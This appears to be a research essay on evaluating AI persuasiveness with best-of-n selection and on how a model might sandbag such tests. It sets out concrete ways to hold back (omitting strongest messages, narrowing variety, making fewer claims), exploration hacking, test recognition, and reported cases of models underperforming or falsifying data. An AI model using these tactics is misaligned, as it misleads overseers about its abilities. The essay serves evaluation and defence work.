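Models given the basic prompt didn't use the approach that worked best, even though the prompt instructs them to make a full effort. In Study 3, they made 4.3 checkable claims per conversation under this prompt and 21.8 when told to use facts and evidence. Drawing more replies under the basic prompt would seldom produce a conversation with that many claims. Models also did worse when they could mix strategies freely than when the prompt specified facts and evidence.

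This also affected the measured gain from selection. In seven of every eight conversations, the judge chose among replies to a prompt other than the most persuasive one. If the prompt said to listen first, for example, all 12 candidates did so. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think their result is probably a lower bound, and they expect a judge choosing among replies to different prompts to do better.

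An evaluator who already knows which prompt works best should use it, then select among the replies to it. The facts-and-evidence prompt is about 2.0 percentage points better than the average of the eight, while a judge with r = 0.5 that had to pick one of the eight prompts would gain only about 0.8 points on average.

The researchers also tried training the Llama models on successful conversations. They removed conversations by the weakest models, predicted each remaining participant's final attitude from their starting attitude and background, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final attitude most exceeded the prediction. Training on 9,270 of these added only 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

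Noise in the training data may explain much of this failure. The published standard errors imply that individual ratings varied by about 16 points after adjustment, a little less than in the bus-fare examples. If the conversations' true effects have a spread of 1 pp, the top quarter, ranked by one person's reaction to each, is truly better than average by only 0.08 pp. With a spread of 3 pp, its lead is about 0.7 pp. The judge was trained on equally noisy reactions, but its training drew patterns from all the conversations, successful or not, which lets much of the noise average out.

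The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved people 3.50 pp more than the August 2024 version, averaged over conversations with and without selection. The two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add 3.19 pp.

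An evaluator who tested the older version with this judge and 20 candidates per reply would have reported 8.9 pp. The newer version reached 11.8 pp without selection. The best-of-20 result was therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI could get from a model of that size with a few more months of training.

Giving the system personal information about the participant made less difference, adding 0.43 pp across the three studies. This information might help more when a judge can use it to choose a reply. For the Llama models without extra persuasion training, it added 0.89 pp with selection and 0.25 pp without, but this difference could be due to chance.

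### More claims, and more false ones

Selection changed what the models said as well as how persuasive they were. With selection, the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. The commercial models' accuracy also fell slightly in both studies, but neither fall was statistically significant. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

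The extra claims probably explain only part of the gain. Comparing the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the Llama models' gain. The judge must also have selected for other qualities, such as which facts a reply used or how well it answered the participant.

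There is also little sign that the false claims persuaded people. In a separate test, the researchers told the larger Llama to make up evidence when that would be more convincing than the truth. It made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt but was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge that favours replies full of specific claims may simply select more errors as well.

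The other successful methods reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues again traced AI's advantage to how much information it could supply quickly. Coached expert human persuaders could match an AI system limited to human reply speed and message length. An evaluator who caps reply length may therefore remove more persuasive power than selection adds.

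### Choosing replies or choosing whole conversations

Choosing the best reply at each turn uses a fixed number of samples much more efficiently than choosing the best complete conversation. A seven-turn conversation with 12 candidates per turn requires 84 replies, enough for 12 complete conversations. If the replies' effects were independent and additive, and the scoring were perfect, the best of 12 complete conversations would be 1.6 standard deviations above the average conversation, while choosing the best reply at every turn would produce a conversation 4.3 standard deviations above it.

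Selecting reply by reply also moves the model further from its usual behaviour than selecting whole conversations. Selecting one of 12 conversations gives a KL divergence of at most 1.57, but selecting one of 12 replies seven times in a row can reach 11.0. The resulting conversation could be one that the model would almost never produce by itself.

The effects of individual replies don't always add up, however. Suppose the bus-fare model could ask a parent about their child's journey to college, get them to work out the yearly cost, and later use that figure to answer their objection about taxes. Suppose also that each of the three steps has a 10% chance of appearing in a single sampled reply, and that the whole plan would add 10 percentage points.

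The judge in the 2025 studies accounted for later turns to some extent, because it predicted the attitude at the end of the conversation. But it was trained on conversations without selection, in which a model that had taken the first step would complete the other two only 1% of the time, so it would value the opening question at about 0.1 pp. If asking a question instead of making an argument usually reduces persuasion by 0.5 pp, the judge would score the question below an argument and the plan would never begin.

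Selection would make the plan much easier to complete. With 12 candidates, each later step has a 72% chance of being available, so both would be available 52% of the time. A judge that recognised the plan would then value the opening question at about 5 pp. The evaluator could bring the judge's estimate closer to this value by retraining it on conversations that used selection, and repeating the process.

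Scoring complete conversations would give the plan full credit, but a sample of 12 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of containing the plan. An evaluator could instead continue the conversation from each candidate reply, with a simulated reader playing the participant, and choose the reply that leads to the best endings. However, simulated readers often predict real people poorly.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar tension in training. One run rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, only for the final outcome of a conversation, another only for shifts in belief along the way, and a third for both. At their best, the three runs won full acceptance in 35.8%, 30.0% and 52.5% of 120 test conversations, respectively. The run that rewarded only shifts in belief moved beliefs as far as the combined run, but was much less likely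 to get full acceptance. Each type of reward was tested in only one run, so the exact figures could easily change, and training a model is different from selecting among its replies. Still, a judge that predicts only attitudes might miss the reply that gets someone to donate or sign.

Selection also has less opportunity to increase persuasion when the model sends only two or three replies, and plans that take several turns are then of no use. Participants in the 2025 studies were paid and stayed for nine minutes on average, even though they could leave after two turns. Someone approached by a campaign online might leave much sooner.

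### Estimating the most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 15.9 pp for their most persuasive conversations, which combined these methods. Ranking all the combinations by measured effect and reporting the highest would tend to overstate how persuasive the best one is. Study 3 alone had 128 combinations of model, prompt, selection and personal information, with an average of 144 people in each. Even if all 128 were equally persuasive, the highest measured effect would be about 3.5 pp above the average by chance.

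The researchers avoided this by keeping each participant's own result out of the choice:

1. They divided the data into parts and set one part aside.
2. They used the rest to train a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict attitude change from each conversation's settings.
3. They predicted the results for the part they had set aside, and repeated the process until every conversation had a prediction.
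4. They measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

The prediction for each conversation came from other people's results, so being unusually easy to persuade couldn't put a participant's own conversation in the top 500. The 15.9 pp estimate is therefore largely free of the winner's curse, though it has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 pp because it rests on only 500 conversations. Among participants who initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp for the average conversation.

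Selection among replies probably contributed little to this result. The newer GPT-4o with selection moved people by 12.74 pp, averaged over all eight prompts. In Study 3, the facts-and-evidence prompt moved people about 3.0 pp more than the average prompt. Adding the two gives about 15.7 pp, close to the reported figure. Selection accounts for only about 1 pp of that, and the rest comes from using the most persuasive model and the best prompt.

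The 500 conversations also contained many more false statements. They averaged 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. If a developer blocks false claims in its product, its users might not be able to reach the 15.9 pp effect, though someone running an open-source model without such a filter could.

A developer or institute that publishes a persuasion result needs to describe the set-up, because the same model can produce different figures. In Study 3, GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 pp with a 200-word message, 10.5 pp in conversation and 11.8 pp in conversation with selection, and all three figures are accurate. Readers need to know how many candidates the model wrote, which prompts produced them, what chose among them, and whether it chose single replies or whole conversations. They also need to know whether the people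 measured for the final figure were different from those whose reactions decided what to select.

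## When the model chooses what it puts into its samples

The model under test writes every message that the evaluator samples, scores and chooses from. If it recognises a test and has a reason to look weak, it can change the distribution those messages are drawn from. For example, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a misaligned model might underperform to avoid the further training or tighter restrictions it expects a high score to bring.

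### Three ways to hold back

Suppose the model's full-effort messages about bus fares would have an average effect of 8 pp and a spread of 3 pp. With a perfect scorer, the best of 100 messages would move people by 15.5 pp on average. The table compares this with the results for three versions of the model that hold something back.

| Model's behaviour | Average message (pp) | Best of 100 (pp) |
|---|---|---|
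| Makes a full effort | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Makes every message 4 pp weaker | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Keeps the average but cuts the spread to 0.5 pp | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Never writes what would have been its strongest 5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

If every message is weaker by the same amount, the best-of-n curve keeps its usual shape. Selection still adds 7.5 pp, so the test seems to be working, but the evaluator would need about 10,000 messages to get back to 15.5 pp. However, the average falls by half, and an evaluator who knows roughly what average to expect may notice.

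Reducing the spread flattens the curve without changing the average. Even the best of 10,000 messages would reach only 9.9 pp, and the evaluator would probably conclude that this model has little to gain from selection. Ordinary training can also produce a flat curve. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that commercial models gained little from selection in 2025 because their replies were so consistent, and nothing in those results points to deliberate underperformance. The evaluator can't determine from a flat curve whether the model reduced the spread deliberately or ordinary training did.

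When the strongest messages are missing, the average falls by only 0.3 pp, too little for most experiments to detect, but the best of 100 falls by 2.8 pp. An evaluator who fits a curve to the top scores and extrapolates from it will get the wrong result, because the data don't include the upper tail.

### Strong messages that almost never appear

A model that tries to leave out its strong messages may still write one occasionally. Suppose its ordinary messages average 8 pp with a spread of 1 pp, but each message has a probability p of being a strong one that moves people by 13 pp. With a perfect scorer, the expected effect of the best of n messages is approximately

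(1 − p)^n × (8 + E(n)) + [1 − (1 − p)^n] × 13

The first part covers samples that contain no strong message, and the second covers samples that contain at least one. The table uses a p of one in 1,000 and compares this model with one that can't write strong messages.

| Messages drawn | Best message if the model has no strong ones (pp) | Best message if one in 1,000 is strong (pp) | Chance of drawing a strong one |
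|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 1% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10% |
| 300 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 95% |

With 100 messages, the two models differ by 0.2 pp on average. This difference comes entirely from the tenth of tests in which a strong message turns up. In the other nine-tenths, the results look exactly like those of the weaker model. The curves separate clearly only as n approaches 1/p, which here is 1,000. If p were one in a million, the evaluator would see an ordinary curve until the sample reached hundreds of thousands of messages.

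Scoring noise makes a strong message even harder to find. Suppose the 100 messages include one that is truly 5 pp better than the average of the rest. With 25 readers per message, that message gets the highest score only about 11% of the time. Since the chance of drawing a strong message was only about 10%, the test finds one about once in 100 tries.

Increasing the number of readers per message from 100 to 400 raises the strong message's chance of winning from about 40% to 89%. The two-round test described earlier raises the 40% to nearly two-thirds with the same 10,000 participants. But these methods only improve the scoring, so they don't help in the nine tests in ten that contain no strong message.

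If a retest confirms that one message is far better than everything else from the same prompt, the evaluator should find out what makes it different and ask the model for that directly, as well as reporting its score. The model may be able to write many more like it and have produced this one by mistake.

### What a persuasive model could leave out

A model can hold back more easily if persuasiveness depends on something simple. The best evidence that it does comes from 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly.

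In a second study, the researchers held AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. These systems averaged 55 words per reply, with a delay of 92 seconds, and were 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than AI systems without the limits (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). This reduction made them about as persuasive as the debaters, who had received about eight hours of coaching.

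The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how understood they felt dropped by 7. The conversations were about as long, at 6.4 turns compared with 6.5, so the AI systems didn't become less persuasive because people lost interest early.

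The study changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also didn't test sandbagging, because the researchers imposed the limits and the models were still trying to persuade people within them. But an evaluator can conclude from the result that about 4 pp of persuasion can depend on features that any language model could vary without much skill.

The number of claims is probably the most important of these. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of several explanations is right. Still, making fewer claims would be a reasonable way for a model to try to appear less persuasive.

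The resulting score might look normal. Without limits, the AI systems moved people by 13.9 pp on average, so a loss of 4.2 pp leaves 9.7 pp, the same as the coached debaters achieved. An evaluator who saw only that figure might report that the model was as persuasive as the best human group. Best-of-n would add little if all the candidate replies were equally short of facts.

Once the evaluator knows which features matter, it can specify them in the prompt instead of leaving them to the model. The bus-fare evaluator already asks for 200 words and could also ask for ten checkable facts, then count them. Counting is necessary because models don't reliably follow such instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked for messages as long as the debaters', some models consistently wrote too much and others too little, and they had to adjust the target every day to get the right average.

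This works only for features that someone has identified and can measure. A message can contain ten facts and still leave out the one that would have changed the reader's mind. The relevant features also depend on the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, which are good at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

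### Exploration hacking

Researchers have studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids certain outputs during this training so that training never reinforces them. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes a model that puts "very low probability" on actions that would perform very well, which corresponds to the small p in the bus-fare example. Like best-of-n, reinforcement learning can't use a strong output that the model doesn't sample.

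This worry was only theoretical for years, until *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models that researchers had prepared for the experiment could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out an ability, while still performing well on related tasks.

How easily a model could do this in a persuasion test depends partly on what it knows. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, exploration hacking is easiest when the model already knows which outputs would score well and when those outputs are very different from weak ones. Its example is a model that knows of a flaw in the Linux operating system that people haven't discovered. The model only has to avoid mentioning the flaw, and random sampling is extremely unlikely to reveal it.

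A strong and a weak persuasive message about bus fares may differ by one sentence, and the model may not predict correctly which is stronger. Language models are poor at predicting which arguments change people's minds, and there is little reason to think they predict much better when the arguments are their own. A model that tried to remove only its best messages would therefore probably let some through and remove some mediocre ones. An evaluator who draws a large sample has a better chance of finding the strong messages that got through.

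But a model doesn't need to identify its best messages if it can leave out a whole ingredient, such as statistics, or use the same mediocre approach every time. And some kinds of manipulation do resemble the Linux flaw. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an AI system that comes across compromising information about an employee and uses it for blackmail. A model with such information could keep it out of every test conversation as easily as it could leave out the flaw, and best-of-n would be almost useless for finding it.

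### What is known about current models

The most direct evidence on current models comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform on evaluations when instructed to, without being caught by monitors designed to look for sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to.

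It does weaken one older reason to think that a model isn't sandbagging, which is that the model can't work out how. Redwood Research gave this reason in its essay on when elicitation bounds risk, and judged that the models of the time could barely manage the reasoning involved. An evaluator can no longer use this reason for Astra.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. It therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. That risk may still apply to the bus-fare evaluation, because the model can probably write a 200-word message, or a deliberately slightly duller one, without writing out its reasoning.

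Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether models would misbehave without being told to. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Falsifying data isn't the same as holding back in a persuasion test, but the low rate illustrates how easily a small sample can miss rare misbehaviour. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the task only 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

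Apollo was reluctant to treat such low rates as reassuring because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. At one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra noted this in its reasoning for 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra did so for 50.6% of samples. The news site Transformer adds that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did, so the true rate of recognition may be higher. A model has to recognise tests in order to underperform only on them, though recognising a test doesn't mean it will underperform.

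Anthropic has checked its own dangerous-capability tests for underperformance. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the company's description of one check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 transcripts and looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or signs that the tested model had considered these. This kind of check can catch a model that refuses or openly thinks about failing. It would have much more trouble catching deliberately weak persuasion, because a dull message looks the same whether or not the model could have written a better one.

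In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that a "helpful-only" version, trained to help without refusing harmful requests, remained well below the capability needed to run an influence operation by itself. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the low score, but deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out. Redwood Research expects helpful-only training to remove a general aversion to harmful tasks, but thinks sandbagging aimed at a few important evaluations could survive it. Still, the model most likely lacked the ability, since running an operation takes planning and coordination as well as persuasive writing.

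None of this is evidence that a current model has deliberately lowered its score on a persuasion test. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing exploration if they have enough information about their training, but that a model able to reason this way won't necessarily act on it. An evaluator in 2026 therefore has good reason to take the possibility seriously, but much less reason to assume that it explains any particular result.

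### How hard it would be to keep up

Holding back would probably be difficult. One reason is that the model would have to do it consistently, even though it chooses its words partly by chance. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 messages on each of 50 policies, or 5,000 in total. To have a 95% chance of writing no strong message among them, the model would have to produce strong messages less often than once in about 97,000.

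In persuasion, however, a slip is easy to miss. Suppose the model writes a strong message once in every 1,000. The 5,000 messages would contain five strong ones on average, but with 25 readers per message, there is still a 59% chance that none of the strong messages wins on its own policy. If one does win and a retest confirms its effect, the evaluator may conclude that this policy was easier to argue for. The model can be about 100 times less consistent than the first calculation suggests and still have a better than even chance of going unnoticed.

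Brown, Kirch and colleagues, in a post about exploration hacking in debates between AI models, make a more general point about consistency. For reinforcement learning to remove underperformance directly, five things have to happen:

1. Training includes inputs on which the model underperforms.
2. The model sometimes slips and does better.
3. The slip changes its score.
4. The change in score leads to a change in the model.
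5. That change carries over to other inputs.

If any one of these conditions fails, the underperformance can persist. In the researchers' experiments, the debating models made plenty of mistakes, the judge penalised them for underperforming, and training changed their behaviour. But the underperformance persisted because progress on one set of questions stopped carrying over to another. It faded when the researchers changed the mix of training questions.

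Best-of-n needs only the first three conditions because it doesn't train the model. But it gains less from each slip, because it keeps only the highest-scoring message, while reinforcement learning can build on many small improvements.

The third condition is the least likely to hold in persuasion. Brown and colleagues found that underperformance was easier to sustain when the judge's scores were noisy, and persuasion scores are very noisy. They expect coarse scores to have the same effect. If the evaluator counts only whether someone donates, a message that raises the donation rate from 10% to 15% changes the result for about one reader in a group of 25, which nobody would notice.

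Another reason for optimism is that a model can't easily underperform at everything. Redwood Research argues that if a model did its research work badly in general, a whole team of engineers would try to improve it, and training would probably remove the problem. The same argument applies to some of the skills behind persuasion. For example, a model that left useful facts out of all its answers would be a bad assistant, and its developer would correct it.

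But developers rarely train a general-purpose model to change people's attitudes, so they have no score that would fall if the model became less persuasive. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that developers usually train models to avoid manipulation, which pushes in the same direction as holding back. A model that was informative when explaining bus fares but less informative when arguing about them could probably stay that way through a lot of ordinary training.

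The remaining possibility is that a model underperforms only on a narrow set of tasks. Redwood Research expects this to look odd compared with both the trend set by earlier models and the model's own results on other tasks. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that solves difficult chemistry problems but fails simple ones about explosives would stand out. Redwood Research concedes that this argument is weaker when nobody knows what score to expect.

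Persuasion is a clear case of that, because earlier models' scores are irregular and no one can rank policies by difficulty in advance, as one might rank maths problems. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 pp across ten policy issues. A model that held back by 4 pp on one issue could easily have stayed within that range. The lead also ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp across groups of participants, so an unusual audience could also explain a low score.

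The reasons to doubt that a model is sandbagging are therefore much stronger for subjects like coding, where scores are precise and developers work hard to improve them. In persuasion, they mainly rule out a model that hides its ability perfectly, so a model could still hide most of its ability most of the time.

### Warning signs

Dassanayake and colleagues recommend testing a model in many contexts, from formal business settings to casual conversation, with varying signs of monitoring. They would treat a sudden improvement when the model believes it isn't being evaluated as strong evidence of sandbagging.

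For bus fares, the evaluator could write half of the requests in the style of a research study and half in the style of a student writing to a local newspaper, then show people the resulting messages in the same format and compare the two average effects. This takes far fewer readers than looking for the best message, because every reader contributes to an average, whichever message they read. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 400 readers per context give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 pp. Detecting a difference of 1 pp takes about 6,300 per context.

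The comparison works well if the model makes all its messages less persuasive in one context, but it is nearly useless if the model leaves out only its strongest 5%. In the earlier example, leaving those out changed the average by about a third of a percentage point, which would take more than 50,000 readers per context to detect.

A difference between contexts also has innocent explanations. In the 2025 experiments, the most and least persuasive of the eight prompts differed by 3.8 pp because they asked for different approaches. The evaluator should therefore keep the instruction the same and vary only the signs of a test. Even then, a model might write more cautiously for research participants than for a newspaper without intending to hide what it can do. Dassanayake and colleagues seem too confident in calling such a difference strong evidence, though it is a good reason to investigate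 further.

It is also hard to create a context that the model takes for ordinary use. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. If the evaluator finds no difference between contexts, the model may have made a full effort throughout, or it may have recognised the test each time and held back. It may also hold back everywhere, including in deployment, in which case users are safe from its full ability only while that behaviour lasts.

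Dassanayake and colleagues also suggest forced variation, which makes it harder for a model to underperform in the same way every time. In a persuasion test, the evaluator could randomly assign each message an approach, an audience and a number of facts to include. A model that would have told a mild story 100 times would then have to write, for example, 20 messages full of statistics and 20 that appeal to fairness. To counter exploration hacking, Redwood Research similarly proposes that people suggest a strategy and then verify that the model follows it competently.

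Anyone can count the statistics in a message, but it is hard to verify that they are the most persuasive ones available, which is the problem the evaluator started with. One possible check is to compare models. If asking for more facts makes an older model's messages 2 percentage points more persuasive but has no effect on a newer model's, the newer model may be choosing weak facts. It might instead have included plenty of facts without being asked, which the evaluator can check by counting them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference between the models, the evaluator would need about 12,500 readers across the four groups.

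Redwood Research mentions a different sign that a model may be hiding its ability, a growing gap between what it can predict and what it can produce. If a model consistently picks out the most persuasive messages written by others but never writes any that good, the evaluator should ask why. Many people can recognise a good speech but can't write one, and the same may be true of models. The lack of a gap doesn't rule out hiding either, since a model that wanted to hide its ability could also judge badly on purpose.

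A model's written reasoning can reveal that it intends to hold back, and monitors that read this reasoning did detect the models that Jang and colleagues had prepared. But OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, mostly because Astra writes less. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning therefore learns less than they would have from an earlier model's.

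Redwood Research doubts that any such method will produce conclusive evidence of sandbagging, or that a developer could do much with the evidence. It regards training the model as the main countermeasure.

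## Changing the model's outputs before sampling

Training is one of several ways to change the output distribution before the evaluator draws any attempts. If a change makes every bus-fare message 2 percentage points more persuasive, the best of 100 messages also becomes 2 points more persuasive. Making the messages more varied can improve the best one by more than that, because the evaluator has a wider range to choose from.

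When people score the messages, greater variety also makes the best one easier to recognise. If e is the standard error of each message's score, the expected true gain from selection is

s² / √(s² + e²) × E(n)

With 100 readers per message, e is 2 pp. The expected gain from choosing the best of 100 messages rises from 1.1 to 3.5 pp when the spread doubles from 1 to 2 pp.

A change can also make rare strong messages common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred.

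### Prompts, temperature and refusals

Varying the prompt is the easiest method because it needs no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The evaluator writes 100 prompts with different strategies, audiences and tones, and draws one message from each. In the earlier example, the spread was 1.5 pp within one prompt and 3 pp across many. With those spreads and 100 readers per message, selection gains 2.3 pp among 100 messages from one prompt and 6.3 pp among messages from 100 prompts.

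The comparison assumes that the single prompt is average. An evaluator who already has a prompt 4 percentage points better than average would do about as well by drawing all 100 messages from it as by using 100 different prompts. A language model can write the 100 prompts, but if it is the model under test, it may leave out the same approaches that it leaves out of its messages.

Raising the sampling temperature requires changing only one setting, which controls how the model picks each word. At temperature T, the sampler raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0, it always picks the most likely word, so 100 drafts would be identical. If one word has a 99% chance and another has a 1% chance, setting T = 1.5 raises the less likely word's chance to 4.5%. If a strong message depends on three such unlikely words, its probability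 rises from one in a million to about one in 11,000.

Raising the temperature also makes mistakes more common. Suppose that at T = 1 each word in a 200-word message has a 0.1% chance of being an error that spoils the message. Then 82% of messages are free of such errors at T = 1, but only 14% are at T = 1.5. Even so, a strong message without errors is about 15 times as likely at T = 1.5. A higher temperature therefore helps in a search for rare messages if the evaluator can easily discard the spoiled ones, though strong, error-free messages are still only one in 82,000, far too rare for a sample of 100.

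Obtaining a version of the model trained not to refuse requires the developer's cooperation or access to the weights. Refusals alone weaken a best-of-n test only slightly. If the model refuses 40 of 100 requests, the evaluator chooses among 60 messages, and E(n) falls from 2.51 to 2.32. Removing refusals matters more when the model declines to use a particular approach, such as frightening the reader, that would have produced the strongest messages.

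### Testing the methods on known hidden ability

To test whether a method recovers ability that a model holds back, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced research models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers measure the model's performance with the password, then see how close a method gets to that level without it.

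Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned this into a contest between two teams. One team prepared three honest models and two that underperformed unless they received a password. Of these two, Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. To find the underperforming models, the other team first spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and measuring internal activity, without training any of them. It judged only one of the five correctly, suspecting all three honest models and calling Cedar "the only model that should be deployed".

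Much of the error came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than two honest models did. On the hacking puzzles, prompting raised Oak's score by 8 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. An evaluator looking for the highest score can still use whichever prompt works best, but can't infer from the size of the improvement whether the model was holding back.

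Training the models not to refuse did not recover any hidden ability. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks got worse. Earlier studies had succeeded with this method, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tasks they tested. If a model is hiding its persuasive ability by writing dull messages about bus fares, training it to answer questions about explosives may not improve those messages.

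### Training on demonstrations

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, which here are demonstrations of the task done well. It requires a source of demonstrations and either access to the model's weights or a developer who will run the training.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested it on coding, maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

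The code explanations are the closest of these tasks to persuasion, because they are free text and people can explain the same fault in different ways. A few demonstrations helped the model a great deal on this task too, but no number of them brought it up to its performance with the password. The model had learned its best explanations through reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations used as demonstrations probably didn't suit it as well. When the demonstrations came from the unlocked version of the model, it performed almost as well as it did with the password, but an evaluator can't get such demonstrations from a model that is holding back.

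Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a less capable model, also recovered less of the locked models' ability. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own full ability, no matter how many demonstrations they received.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared methods of this kind in *The Elicitation Game*. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Adjusting the models' internal activity failed, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

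In the second phase of the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the searching team could train the models and used only one demonstration per task. The team took a transcript of Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, solving a problem, trained each model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. This restored Cedar's full performance on every task it was trained on, and the team correctly changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking puzzles, but a later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

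That is far more than the 13 points Oak gained from the password, so the training must have done more than remove the underperformance. Honest models also sometimes improved, with one gaining 10 points on difficult science questions and another gaining 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Even with this training, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

An evaluator who wants to show that a model was sandbagging can't rely on a higher score after training. The score is more useful as an upper bound on what the model could do, because a campaign office with access to the weights could run the same training. If users can reach the model only through the developer's website, the higher score may overstate what they could get from it.

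### Repeated selection and reinforcement learning

If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise good answers, researchers can train the model on its own best answers. In the simplest version that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model answered 640 problems once each. The researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, then repeated the process with the updated model. They ran 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 scored answers.

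This method and a related one based on comparing pairs of answers recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and code explanations, provided the locked model's initial answers were good enough. Results were worse in maths, where the initial answers were so poor that the model seldom produced anything worth reinforcing. Starting with some medium-quality demonstrations often reduced the number of rounds needed.

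Greenblatt and colleagues measured all of this at temperature 0, using only the most likely answer to each problem. We therefore can't tell from their results how often a larger sample from the locked model would have contained a full-ability answer, which an evaluator using best-of-n alone would want to know.

Repeated selection works better with noisy scores than a single best-of-n test. In the earlier example, one message in 1,000 is 5 percentage points better than the rest, and each message gets 25 readers. A strong message in a batch of 100 seldom comes first, but it has a 47% chance of reaching the top tenth. If training makes the model write strong messages as often as they appear in the top tenth, each round makes them 4.7 times as common. After three successful rounds, nearly one message in ten would be strong, and best-of-n would easily find one.

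The first success may take a while, because a round of 640 messages has only about a one-in-four chance of containing a strong message that also reaches the top tenth. Training on rounds without one could make strong messages even rarer. Using people to score the messages would also be very expensive. Having 25 people read each of 32,000 messages would take 800,000 participants and cost $2 million at $2.50 per person.

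Reinforcement learning adjusts the model more continuously. Redwood Research describes it as reasonably but not extremely efficient at recovering ability from password-locked models. In persuasion, it has mostly relied on simulated readers. Cheng and You trained a small model this way, and it learned to include more information but still did worse than frontier models. A developer could train a frontier model the same way, and the gain would depend heavily on the quality of the score.

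Training has an advantage over one large best-of-n sample because the model retains the persuasive techniques it discovers, but it also learns whatever the judge mistakenly rewards. A stock phrase that the judge overrates can spoil one best-of-n test. After reinforcement learning, nearly every message might contain that phrase, leaving few alternatives for a later round of human testing.

### Noise in the weights and edits to internal activity

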